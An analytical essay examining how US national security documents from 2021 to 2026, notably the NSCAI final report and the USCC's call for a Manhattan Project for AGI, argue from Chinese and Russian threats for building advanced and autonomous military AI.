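# How United States national security strategy documents use rival threats to justify advanced and autonomous AI

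## The documents and the structure of their argument

Since 2021, US officials and advisers have argued in a series of public documents that the country must build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), or put more of it into military and intelligence service, because its rivals, chiefly China, are doing so. This reasoning can be called the defensive-necessity argument, which holds that a country must build or field a kind of AI because a rival's AI would otherwise endanger it. Governments have reasoned the same way about bombers and missiles, and sometimes they were right. Whether they are right about AI depends on which AI and which threat they mean, and the four main documents differ on both.

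The main events run as follows.

- March 2021: the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* goes to the president and Congress.
- October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI, which calls for a separate memorandum on national security.
- 24 October 2024: that memorandum follows, as Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25 for short.
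- 19 November 2024: Congress receives the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024).
- January 2025: President Donald Trump takes office again, rescinds Biden's 2023 order and signs Executive Order 14179, in which the White House gives itself 180 days to write an action plan for AI.
- 23 July 2025: the plan appears, under the title White House's *America's AI Action Plan*.
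- June 2026: Trump replaces NSM-25 with a directive of his own, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).
- 18 November 2026: the China commission publishes its latest yearly volume, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), with a chapter on China's efforts to control every layer of AI technology.

### Who wrote them, and whom they bind

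Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act for fiscal year 2019. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members, who were technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The law required the commissioners to study national competitiveness and ways to keep a technological advantage, as well as the risks of using AI militarily and the ethical concerns.

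*Congressional Commissions* (2026), an overview by Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service, reports that policy commissions "lack the power to implement their recommendations" and that some people complain decision-makers mostly ignore them. That complaint does not fit the 2021 commission very well. Its members supplied draft bills and draft executive orders along with their advice, and Congress wrote a number of their interim recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021 before the final report came out.

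The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is older, and its task is narrower. Congress created it in October 2000 to report every year on how trade and economic relations with China affect national security. The commission's *Fact Sheet* explains that four congressional leaders, two from each chamber, each pick three members for two-year terms. Whether a very capable AI might endanger the state that builds it is at best marginal to the commission's task.

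All 12 commissioners voted to approve the 2024 report and its 32 recommendations. They marked ten of these as the most important, and the first of the ten is a government programme to acquire artificial general intelligence. The commissioners voted on the whole report, which also covers cheap online imports, Taiwan and many other subjects, so their unanimity is weaker evidence of support for that recommendation than a separate vote would be. The text was current as of 11 October 2024, about two weeks before Biden signed NSM-25, so it was not a response to the memorandum.

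NSM-25 was an order that Biden addressed to 26 office-holders, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. It set out what they "shall" do and by when. For instance, it allowed 45 days to form a coordinating group of chief AI officers and 180 days for departments to issue guidance on managing the risks of AI in national security systems. A presidential directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, according to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*, and it stays in force under a new president until that president acts. NSM-25 lasted about nineteen months, well past the end of Biden's term. It bound only federal agencies, depended on Congress for money, and gave no outsider a right to sue if an agency fell short.

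It also had a classified annex, part of which dealt with countering adversaries' use of AI. The China commission received classified briefings too. Readers outside government therefore see only some of the evidence for the threat, which makes it hard for them to judge arguments that start from it. The classified evidence could be stronger than the public evidence, or it could add little.

According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, three of Trump's senior officials wrote the AI Action Plan: Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser; David Sacks, then special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. The body of the plan, as reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, consists largely of bullet points under the heading "Recommended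 Policy Actions". Its stated objective, as quoted by the think tank CNAS (2025), is "to articulate policy recommendations", so the plan itself is not binding. But the agencies it names work for the president, who can turn any item into an order, whereas a commission cannot do this with its own recommendations. CSET noted that three executive orders put parts of the plan into effect.

The most ambitious proposal in the four documents, a national programme to reach artificial general intelligence, came from a body that can only make recommendations. Only one of the four documents was ever binding, and it no longer is.

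### AI, frontier models, AGI and autonomy

Federal law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments to meet objectives set by people. Trump's order of January 2025 and his memorandum of June 2026 both adopt that definition by reference. The definition covers spam filters, programs that pick out tanks in satellite photographs, and chatbots, so a sentence such as "we need AI to defend ourselves against AI" can refer to very different purchases.

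Biden's NSM-25 uses the narrower term "frontier model" for a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. The definition is relative, so a model stops qualifying as newer ones surpass it, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is meant to be a fixed threshold. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described it as systems that are at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched an ordinary professional in every field would meet the first condition but not the second. A programme to "acquire AGI" would therefore have two different end points, depending on which condition its managers adopted.

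Autonomy concerns who decides and has little to do with how capable the system is. A warship's software could respond to incoming missiles with three degrees of autonomy. It may assist a human decision by tracking the missiles and advising which to shoot first, while an officer gives the order to fire. It may act under supervision, firing by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. Or it may act alone, choosing and shooting its targets after the officer switches it on, with nobody able to step in.

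Pentagon policy defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The ship's system meets that definition whether it acts alone or under the supervision of an officer who could override it. In practice, the difference between the two depends on how much time the officer has to intervene. An officer with only two seconds to use a veto can provide little supervision.

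How capable a system is does not determine how autonomous it is. A contact mine contains no AI, yet it detonates without anyone deciding that it should. A frontier model that drafts summaries for an intelligence analyst may be among the most capable systems in the world, but it only assists. An argument for more capable AI is therefore not by itself an argument for more autonomous AI, though the two often appear together.

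### Five premises and a conclusion

Put in order, the defensive-necessity argument needs five premises.

1. Threat: a rival has, or will soon have, AI that can do serious harm.
2. Inadequacy: present defences, or defences run by people alone, cannot meet that threat.
3. Remedy: building or fielding the proposed AI would meet it.
4. No alternative: treaties, export controls, hardening (making the targets more difficult to attack) or deterrence would not do instead.
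5. Cost: the dangers of building the AI are smaller than the dangers of going without it.

It follows from these premises that the country must build or field the proposed AI. Official documents rarely lay out their reasoning in numbered steps, and a text can argue at length that the threat is real while assuming the remedy without defending it.

In NSM-25, Biden named radar among the technologies that gave American security institutions an edge, and Britain's development of it in the 1930s illustrates the argument clearly. Germany was building a bomber force that could reach British cities (threat). Britain relied on observers and on concrete sound mirrors along the coast, which gave a few minutes' warning at best (inadequacy). Radar could detect aircraft far out to sea, early enough for fighters to intercept them (remedy). Disarmament talks in Geneva had collapsed, and keeping fighters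 constantly in the air would have worn out the pilots and aircraft (no alternative). The masts cost money, but a radar station could not bomb anyone or harm its operators by acting against them (cost). All five premises held, and Britain was right to build radar.

The case for radar depends on all five premises, and the conclusion no longer follows if any one of them is removed. Without German bombers, the stations would have had nothing to detect. If the sound mirrors had given half an hour's warning, Britain would not have needed radar. If the sets had been unable to tell aircraft from weather, they would have been useless, however grave the threat. A disarmament treaty that held would have protected Britain more cheaply. And if the radio signals had guided the bombers to London, radar would have left Britain worse off.

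The dispute over missile defence in the late 1960s also shows that even a well-documented threat does not determine what to build. Nobody in Washington doubted that Soviet nuclear missiles existed, or that the United States had no means of stopping them. Critics of a national defence system attacked the later premises. They argued that decoys and extra warheads would defeat the interceptors and cost less, and that building the system would push the Soviet Union to build more missiles. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that limited such defences on both sides.

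If a premise is false, this argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. The United States might have good reasons to put AI into its armed forces that have nothing to do with a rival, such as cheaper logistics.

If a reader gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. The premises are not independent, because a rival with much better AI would make the threat graver and the existing defences weaker at the same time. This raises the chance that all five are true, but however the premises are linked, that chance cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely premise.

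A government may reasonably act on a one-in-three chance, just as people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. But the argument is then about insurance rather than necessity. Because the defence may never be needed, the argument depends mostly on the premise that the defence is not itself dangerous. That premise was easy to accept for radar, but for frontier AI it is one of the main points in dispute. The Trump administration's Action Plan concedes part of the objection when it says that the inner workings of these systems are "poorly understood" and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

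### Fielding and leading

The phrase "build or field" in the conclusion covers two different policies. One is to field AI now against a particular kind of attack, and the other is to stay ahead of a rival in AI generally.

The 2021 NSCAI report makes both the defence argument and the leadership argument, a few paragraphs apart in its opening letter. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that the country could not defend itself against AI-enabled threats without AI of its own, and that it must win the AI competition with China. The report's two halves follow the same division, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition* lists them as "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". The China commission's call for an AGI programme is about leading. Biden's memorandum and the Action Plan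 make both arguments but emphasise leading. The Action Plan describes a race for global dominance and also says, in a line quoted by Defense One (2025), that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI to keep their preeminence.

The five premises mean different things in the two cases, and so they need different evidence.

| Premise | Fielding | Leading |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A kind of attack, such as AI-run intrusion into power grids | A rival with better AI than one's own |
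| Inadequacy | Existing defences are too slow or too few | The present lead is too small, or shrinking |
| Remedy | The proposed system stops that attack | Being ahead brings safety |
| No alternative | Repairing weak software or deterring the attacker would not be enough | Export controls or an agreement would not hold the rival back |
| Cost | The system's mistakes do less harm than the attack | Fast development is less dangerous than second place |

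The case for fielding AI can support autonomy directly. If an attack unfolds at machine speed, too fast for a person to decide each step, then a defence that waits for a person will lose, and only one in which the machine acts before a person decides will work. Anyone who accepts these premises about speed has to accept some autonomy, at least for that attack and that defence.

The case for leading in AI does not by itself justify autonomous weapons. A country could have the best models, the most advanced chips and the strongest researchers, and still require an officer to approve every shot. Justifying autonomy requires a further claim, for example that a rival who lets its machines act alone will gain more from weaker AI than a cautious leader gains from better AI. That may be true in some kinds of fighting, but it needs separate evidence, which a lead in benchmark scores does not provide.

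It is easy to slip from one conclusion to the other because every premise uses the same word, AI. Swarms of cheap drones are a good reason to buy software that can track and shoot down drones, but a much poorer reason to fund AGI, unless someone shows that AGI would stop drones better or sooner. The two goals also differ because a defence against a given attack is finished, for a while, when it works, whereas a lead lasts only until the rival's next advance. Two countries cannot both be ahead, though both can have good defences against intrusion.

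## The case from speed: the 2021 National Security Commission on AI

Of the four documents, the 2021 report contains the fullest case for fielding AI against particular kinds of attack, and that case depends on speed. In the executive summary, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wrote that defending without AI against adversaries who use it "at machine speeds" is "an invitation to disaster", because people would not keep up with AI-enabled cyber attacks, disinformation, drone swarms or missiles without help from machines.

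### How the argument runs

The commissioners spread their reasoning over the chair's letter, the executive summary and the early chapters. Put together, it has six steps.

1. A machine can perceive, evaluate and act faster than a person, and more accurately, which is an advantage in any contest.
2. Much of the software is free and the hardware is on open sale, so hostile states, criminals and terrorists will all get it.
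3. They will reach for it early in a conflict, often without starting an open war.
4. Their attacks will come too fast, or in too great a number, for people to handle alone.
5. Defenders with AI of their own can keep up.
6. The US government has little AI in service, so it must adopt it quickly and be "AI-ready" by 2025.

The first three steps make up the threat premise, the fourth is the inadequacy premise and the fifth is the remedy premise. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), released for public comment that January, describes the fourth in detail. According to the draft, AI would cut decision time from minutes to seconds, and even the best operator could not fend off many machines making thousands of manoeuvres a second. The Law Society of Ireland's *Killer robots get go-ahead in US report* (2021) quotes the phrase about compressed decision times from the March text, so the point remained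 after editing.

But the commissioners conflated speed with volume, and only speed is a reason for machines to act before people do. A missile leaves the defender very little time, and an officer who must approve every interception of a salvo may lose the ship. A disinformation campaign can last for weeks, and it overwhelms the defender with a million messages, each written for one reader. That volume is a reason for machines to assist people, because software can sort the messages for human analysts, who then decide what to do about them, and nothing is lost by the wait.

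The commissioners gave less space to alternatives and costs. In NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the summary of the first chapter, they conceded that AI "can't defend inherently vulnerable digital infrastructure". They asked Congress to keep carrying out the advice of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an earlier panel on cyber defence, and to build AI defences on that foundation. In the draft they added that American defences had failed against far more elementary attacks. They therefore put hardening networks ahead of adding AI, which is a weaker position than claiming that AI is necessary, at least for networks that ordinary repairs would protect.

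The commission admitted in its draft that some current AI systems were "narrow and brittle" and that all of them needed rigorous testing. It answered that delay is also dangerous, because it leaves the next generation to fight a modern enemy with old tools. This is a fair point, but it does not establish which of the two risks is larger.

### The threats and the evidence for them

Schmidt and Work expected states, criminals and terrorists to mount AI-powered cyber attacks and to turn shop-bought drones into "smart weapons". When discussing states, the commissioners wrote mostly about China and Russia.

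In its chapter on emerging threats, the commission listed five dangers that "already have been, or soon will be" in use against the United States. The table separates those that had already happened from those that had not, and adds the two physical threats from the executive summary. Several of the examples come from the January draft.

| Threat | Attackers | What the commissioners cited | Standing in 2021 |
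|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | China, Russia | Taiwanese officials' statement that China tested AI-powered disinformation in the 2020 election; fake journalists with AI-generated portraits | Some use, on thin evidence |
| Harvesting of personal data | China above all | Thefts from the US government's personnel office and the credit agency Equifax | Real thefts; AI analysis of the data a fear |
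| Faster cyber attacks | Russia, China, hackers | Malware that keeps changing its form; research tools that find weak points | Real automation; AI-run campaigns a forecast |
| Attacks on AI systems | Attackers in general | Cases involving commercial systems | Real in business; a forecast for the military |
| Engineered pathogens | States with looser ethical rules | The COVID-19 pandemic, as a sign of what a pathogen can do; Chinese genetic databases | Forecast |
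| Drones and swarms | States, criminals, terrorists | Azerbaijan's drones and loitering munitions in its 2020 war with Armenia; Chinese investment in swarms | Real drones; AI-run swarms a forecast |
| AI-enabled missile attacks | Military rivals | No instance in the letter or executive summary | Forecast |

Some of the commission's evidence supports less than it seems to. The commissioners reported that malware which changes its form makes up more than 90 per cent of malicious programs, but a program can rewrite itself by simple rules, without AI. Their draft also cited NotPetya, the 2017 Russian attack that did billions of dollars of damage worldwide, and called it basic automated malware. NotPetya is good evidence that fast software beats slow defenders, but it doesn't show that rivals had AI weapons, and it would have been just as fast against a country that led the world in AI.

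The commission's threat premise was mostly a forecast in 2021. The commissioners called the AI-enabled attacks to date "limited", though also the tip of an iceberg, and wrote that adversaries "do not need AI" to hack networks, steal data or interfere in elections. At the meeting that approved the report, Work, the vice chair, spoke of AI-enabled threats as a danger "in the future", according to The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds*. Relying on a forecast is not a fault in itself, since armed forces take years to buy equipment and a defence that arrives after the attack is useless. But the forecast needs to be checked against what happened later.

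AI systems can themselves be attacked, which also weakens the premise that AI is the remedy. Attackers can poison the data a system learns from or craft inputs that fool it, and every AI defence the government installs gives them another target. The commissioners cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. They proposed dedicated teams to attack the government's own AI and find its faults before adversaries do.

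### From assistance to autonomous weapons

The warning about disaster supports a modest request, because software that only advises people would give them "the assistance of AI-enabled machines" the commission says they need. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, the summary of the third chapter, likewise says that many military uses of AI would "complement, rather than supplant" people, and that human-centred warfare should remain the standard for the foreseeable future. Yet the commissioners also wanted new concepts for handing machines "increasingly complex tasks". Information about a target usually passes from a sensor through several people to whoever can shoot, and AI would take over some of those steps.

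The fourth chapter of the NSCAI report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, argues that once a person has authorised an attack on "a target or group of targets", a machine may complete the remaining steps by itself and the person is still accountable. How many steps it may take alone depends on how predictable the system is, how grave the threat is and how much time there is to act. A weapon operating for a long time in a city may need frequent reapproval, while the same weapon under water or in space may need it less often. The commissioners called a rule that a person must approve every step "neither realistic nor desirable", because commanders might avoid such a rule by using unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

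Time is only one factor in that list, and the chapter's main argument for autonomous weapons is about accuracy. The commissioners cited a study that found mistaken identity caused about half of the incidents in Afghanistan in which US forces harmed civilians, and they hoped better target recognition would prevent some of these. At a public session in January 2021, Work said that autonomous weapons should make fewer such mistakes than people, and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis" (Dastin and Dave, *US commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, Reuters). Pursuing the hypothesis justifies research and trials, but not yet putting the weapons into service.

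The commissioners therefore claimed separately that the country needs AI to keep up with fast attacks and that it may lawfully use autonomous weapons. In the fourth chapter, they described speed mostly as a hazard, because they feared that competition would push states to field untested systems and to favour designs that react faster, leaving less time for human oversight. They did not argue there that the country must have autonomous weapons because people are too slow, although a reader could easily combine the two claims into that one.

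### The case against a treaty

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations, under a convention that restricts certain conventional arms. By January 2021, thirty countries wanted a ban, according to campaigners cited by Dastin and Dave. The commissioners opposed a ban, arguing that such weapons can be lawful, that the Pentagon's procedures are good enough to keep them lawful, and that rivals seem to have no equivalent procedures.

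The legal judgment concerns three requirements of the law of war: an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, must not cause civilian deaths that are excessive relative to the military gain, and must be accountable for the result. The commission thought machines could help with the first. It left human commanders to weigh civilian deaths against military gain, and held that they are as accountable for an autonomous weapon as for any other.

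In a position published by the online journal Just Security in March 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target. The user therefore does not know exactly where or when the weapon will strike, or whom it will kill, which makes it hard to make the judgments that the law requires. The objection bears on the commission's phrase "group of targets". A commander who authorises an attack on five tanks in an empty desert knows nearly everything relevant to those judgments. A commander who authorises attacks on any armed vehicle in a district over the next six hours does not, because a school bus may arrive during that time. The commissioners accepted part of this objection when they asked for more frequent approval in cities. However, they wanted case-by-case judgment, while the ICRC wanted firm limits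 on where and against what such weapons may operate, and a human able to intervene and switch them off. The ICRC also suggested excluding weapons that target people directly.

Accountability is a harder problem for the commission. Human Rights Watch's *Robots Aren't Better Soldiers than Humans* (2020) warns that programmers, manufacturers and soldiers could all escape liability for unlawful deaths caused by a fully autonomous weapon. In a note, the commission replied that a commander is clearly accountable for a well-designed, well-tested system that "correctly carries out the commander's intent". But critics worry about systems that do something their commander did not intend. For that case, the commission said only that states must design, test and use their weapons properly and set up rigorous procedures, including ones for individual accountability.

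The commission based its confidence in the Pentagon's procedures on legal reviews of new weapons, lawyers who advise commanders in the field, and a 2012 directive that requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Later critics found this too trusting. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings and the erosion of human oversight among the new risks of weapons that use AI for targeting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for certification before the government awards a contract, arguing that a system's design largely determines how well anyone can oversee it later.

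Against a treaty as such, the commissioners gave three reasons.

Governments had talked since 2014 without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is, and a ban with a loose definition might outlaw systems that the United States already had. The ICRC replied that it and the United States already understand the term in much the same way. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* defends a binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Because that duty would govern what people do, negotiators would not have to list forbidden machines, but they would still have to agree on what "meaningful" requires.

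The commission's best argument against a ban on autonomous weapons is that compliance would be hard to verify. Whether a drone waits for an order or picks its own target may depend on a few lines of code, and the two versions look the same from outside. Inspectors would need access to that code at short notice, and no government is likely to hand over its weapons software. The argument would count equally against a binding duty of human control.

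The commissioners argued that Russian and Chinese promises "likely would be empty", so a treaty would restrain only the states that keep their word. They wrote that Russia had sent poorly performing robot vehicles into combat in Syria, and that the Chinese firm Ziyan advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously. These examples show that the two countries build such weapons and may test them badly, but they don't show either government breaking a treaty it has signed. The commissioners could have made a stronger case by citing the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

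They added that a ban would divide the alliance if some allies joined and the United States did not. A note to the chapter states that, as of March 2021, no country that has a mutual defence agreement with the United States had expressed support for a ban. But the campaigners' list of supporters included Brazil, which, like the United States, is a party to the 1947 Rio Treaty, a mutual defence pact of American states. The note therefore seems to hold only for closer allies, such as NATO members.

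### Escalation and the limits the commission proposed

The commissioners and their critics were much closer on escalation. NSCAI warned that the unchecked spread of autonomous weapons could start or widen a war that nobody wanted. A system might malfunction, two systems might interact in untested ways, or a machine or a person might misread a signal, and the faster pace would leave less time to calm things down. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021), an article for the Arms Control Association, describes an informal meeting on 24 November 2020 at which arms control experts raised this danger with the commission's representatives. Their main fear was that commanders on both sides would rely on AI and that the fighting would move too fast for people to understand, possibly leading to the early use of nuclear weapons. They asked for human control of nuclear decisions, automatic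 "tripwires" that block an escalatory step until a person approves it, and talks with Russia and China. Klare reported that the commission's report included all of these proposals in some form, and the published chapter does contain them.

The chapter has five recommendations.

- The United States should state publicly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. AI could still help with early warning.
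- It should discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia in an existing dialogue and set up a similar one with China. The talks might lead to an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, and to shared tripwires.
- It should work out standards with its allies for developing, testing and using the weapons.
- It should look for ways to verify future agreements, such as tamper-proof records of what a weapon did, which inspectors could spot-check.
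- It should fund research on features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming a weapon. The precedent is the electronic lock for nuclear warheads, a technology that Washington shared with Moscow in the 1970s.

The nuclear proposal is hard to reconcile with the case against a treaty. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify a pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear launch, and supported one anyway, because a country that trusts the others not to automate has less reason to automate its own forces. They called this a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma an unverifiable promise gives neither side a reason to hold back. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to each side, joint automation 1, and restraint while the other side automates 0. If automating alone is worth 4, each side automates regardless of what the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma.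 If automating alone is worth only 2, because a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake also endangers its owner, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which a pledge can help even without inspectors.

The disagreement over a wider treaty is partly about the incentives autonomous weapons create. The commissioners were right to distrust promises of restraint if these weapons give a large advantage to whoever fields them alone, but such promises could do some good if the weapons mostly bring their owners accidents and escalation. On nuclear launch, China has since moved closer to the commission's position. The commission had found Chinese representatives hesitant to make the pledge, but in November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed that people should control the decision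 to use nuclear weapons.

Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Dastin and Dave that the commission's focus on matching Chinese and Russian investments "only serves to encourage arms races". The commissioners thought the danger came mainly from other countries' weapons, which they expected to be less well tested, and proposed talks and standards in response. Good testing at home is only a partial answer. The Pentagon cannot test its systems against Chinese software it has never seen, so two carefully tested systems might still trigger each other.

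### What changed between January and March

The commissioners revised the fourth chapter after the draft. Most of their changes made the claims easier to defend.

In its January draft, NSCAI wrote that a ban on autonomous weapons "is not in the interest" of US or international security. The final report in March said a ban was "not currently" in that interest, which leaves room for a later change of position. The number of recommendations rose from four to five. The draft stated that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths if "properly designed", and the final text expanded this condition to "properly designed, tested, and used". NSCAI also softened its claim that better target recognition "can" reduce mistaken identity, writing in the final text that it has "the potential to" do so.

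The passage on China changed most. According to the draft, China had already developed autonomous weapon systems and its government was exporting autonomous armed drones to the Middle East. In the final version, China is pursuing more autonomous functions and exporting armed drones that have some of them. A drone that flies and lands by itself has autonomous functions but is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks its targets. The commission thus withdrew its firmest claim that the chief rival already had such weapons. It made its claim about Russia firmer, dropping the word "reportedly" from the sentence about robot vehicles in Syria.

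The draft's introduction applies the warning about disaster to all "AI-capable adversaries", but the final executive summary applies it only to those "operating at machine speeds". The narrower warning is more plausible, though the list of attacks that follows it still includes disinformation.

### The commissioners' industry ties

Several commissioners ran or worked for companies that stood to sell the government what the report recommended, so it is natural to suspect that the panel would find AI indispensable. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business and was about to become Amazon's chief executive; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; and Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google's cloud business. Schmidt had been chief executive of Google. The report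 recommended a national research infrastructure of cloud computing and data and a common digital infrastructure at the Pentagon, and in their letter Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for AI research "a modest down payment".

VentureBeat reported that Moore and Horvitz abstained, because of perceived conflicts of interest, on the second and eleventh chapters, which cover the Pentagon's digital foundations and domestic AI innovation. The companies' interest was most direct in those chapters. VentureBeat mentioned no abstentions by Catz or Jassy, or by anyone on the chapters about threats and weapons. Schmidt said at the final meeting that the recommendations distilled the views of "hundreds and hundreds of experts". That partly answers the concern about conflicts of interest, but the commissioners chose which experts' advice to take.

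The commissioners' ties to industry do not make any premise false. A cloud company profits if the Pentagon buys AI, whether or not drone swarms are a real danger. The members from industry also did not always argue for speed. A commissioner from Microsoft warned in the January session that pressure to build fast-reacting machines could escalate conflicts, and Schmidt argued in 2025 against a crash programme for superintelligent AI. The ties matter most where the commissioners asked readers to trust their judgment. They did so in much of the report, because much of the threat premise was a forecast, as was the claim that the remedy would work.

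### "AI-ready" by 2025

NSCAI defined an AI-ready Pentagon as one whose personnel have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software for "ubiquitous AI integration" in training, exercises and operations. The commission recommended that the Pentagon set performance goals and define a joint network for all the armed services by the end of 2021. It also recommended giving up older systems ill-suited to the new kind of war. The executive summary calls the shortage of skilled people the greatest obstacle.

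In August 2023 the Atlantic Council (2023), a Washington think tank, found that the Pentagon's risk-averse culture and divided bureaucracy were slowing the purchase, testing and adoption of systems in which people and AI work together. In July 2025, less than six months before the commission's deadline, the Trump administration was still urging the armed forces to adopt AI. Neither statement measures readiness, and the commission's definition includes no figure for testing whether the Pentagon has met it. On this evidence, though, the Pentagon was behind schedule in 2023 and had not reached "ubiquitous" AI by mid-2025.

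The commissioners warned in 2021 that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage "within the next decade" if they did not speed up. That decade runs to 2031, so the missed pace is little evidence of whether the warning was right.

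## The case for being first: the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

The 2021 commission wanted American forces to use AI so that they could keep up with particular attacks. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) instead called for a publicly funded race to build AGI. It listed this recommendation first but wrote very little to support it.

### What the commissioners asked for

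The 2024 annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and named two tools for doing so.

Under the first measure, Congress would fund multiyear contracts and let the executive branch sign them with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, at a pace and scale that fits "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". Agencies usually depend on money that Congress votes each year, but a company may need four or five years to build a data centre and its power supply. A longer contract shifts some of the company's risk to the government, and makes it harder for the government to leave a failing project.

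The second tool is a "DX rating" from the secretary of defense for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that lets the government move its orders ahead of other customers'. The system has two ratings, DO and DX. American suppliers must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before both. If a factory could finish only one of the batches of transformers it had promised for June, the AGI project's DX order would come before an army base's DO order and a power company's unrated one. The Pentagon keeps DX for a short list of programmes, such as nuclear missile submarines, and in 2007 added the mine-resistant trucks that troops needed in Iraq.

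A DX rating moves an order ahead of others without adding production capacity, and it works because few orders carry it. If the Pentagon gave it to a whole "ecosystem" of chips, transformers and cooling equipment, thousands of orders would have top priority and the rating would no longer determine which to fill first. The rating also binds only suppliers in the United States, while a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced AI chips. Washington could require Nvidia, which designs and sells such chips, to serve the project first, but it could not require TSMC to produce more of them in Taiwan.

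The recommendation does not specify a budget, a deadline, a lead agency or a test for deciding when AGI has arrived. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios in early 2025 that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

### Why being first would matter

In their chapter on technology, the commissioners wrote that whichever country gains a lead in key technologies, above all those "with first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power in its favour. When the report came out, Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He added that China was "racing towards AGI". Kuiken argued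 that everyone is heading for AGI, so the United States must get there first.

A stronger form of this argument starts from the premise that AGI could do the work of scientists and engineers in every field, including AI research. The first country to have it would improve its weapons, chips and medicines faster than anyone else. It would also improve its AI faster, so a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could close it. If that is right, second place is worth little, and a government would be reckless to leave the outcome to companies that answer to shareholders. But neither the recommendation nor the commission's summary of the technology chapter includes the crucial step, AI that speeds up its own improvement. Without that step, being first to AGI matters about as much as being first to any other important technology.

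The advantage of being first varies a lot between technologies. The chapter covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, and batteries count against the general rule. Japan's Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1991, but China now dominates the industry, largely because of what the commissioners called "substantial and sustained subsidies". Helberg's wording is also more careful than the recommendation. He spoke of the first country to *exploit* a change, while the programme aims to be the first to *acquire* AGI. A country could acquire AGI first and still be slow to use it.

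The commissioners argued that China posed a threat broader than AGI. They found that China was investing heavily in AI, including for unmanned military systems, data processing, decision-making and "cognitive warfare" (attempts to shape what an opponent thinks).

The commissioners' findings mostly suggest that the existing American position was adequate. They judged that the United States and its partners were ahead in advanced chips, and that the United States led in computing power and AI models. Data was the only area where they credited each side with advantages. They wrote that China was having "mixed success", though it was moving quickly and had found ways around some export controls. They never claimed that American companies would lose the lead if left to themselves, although a shrinking lead can be a good reason to act.

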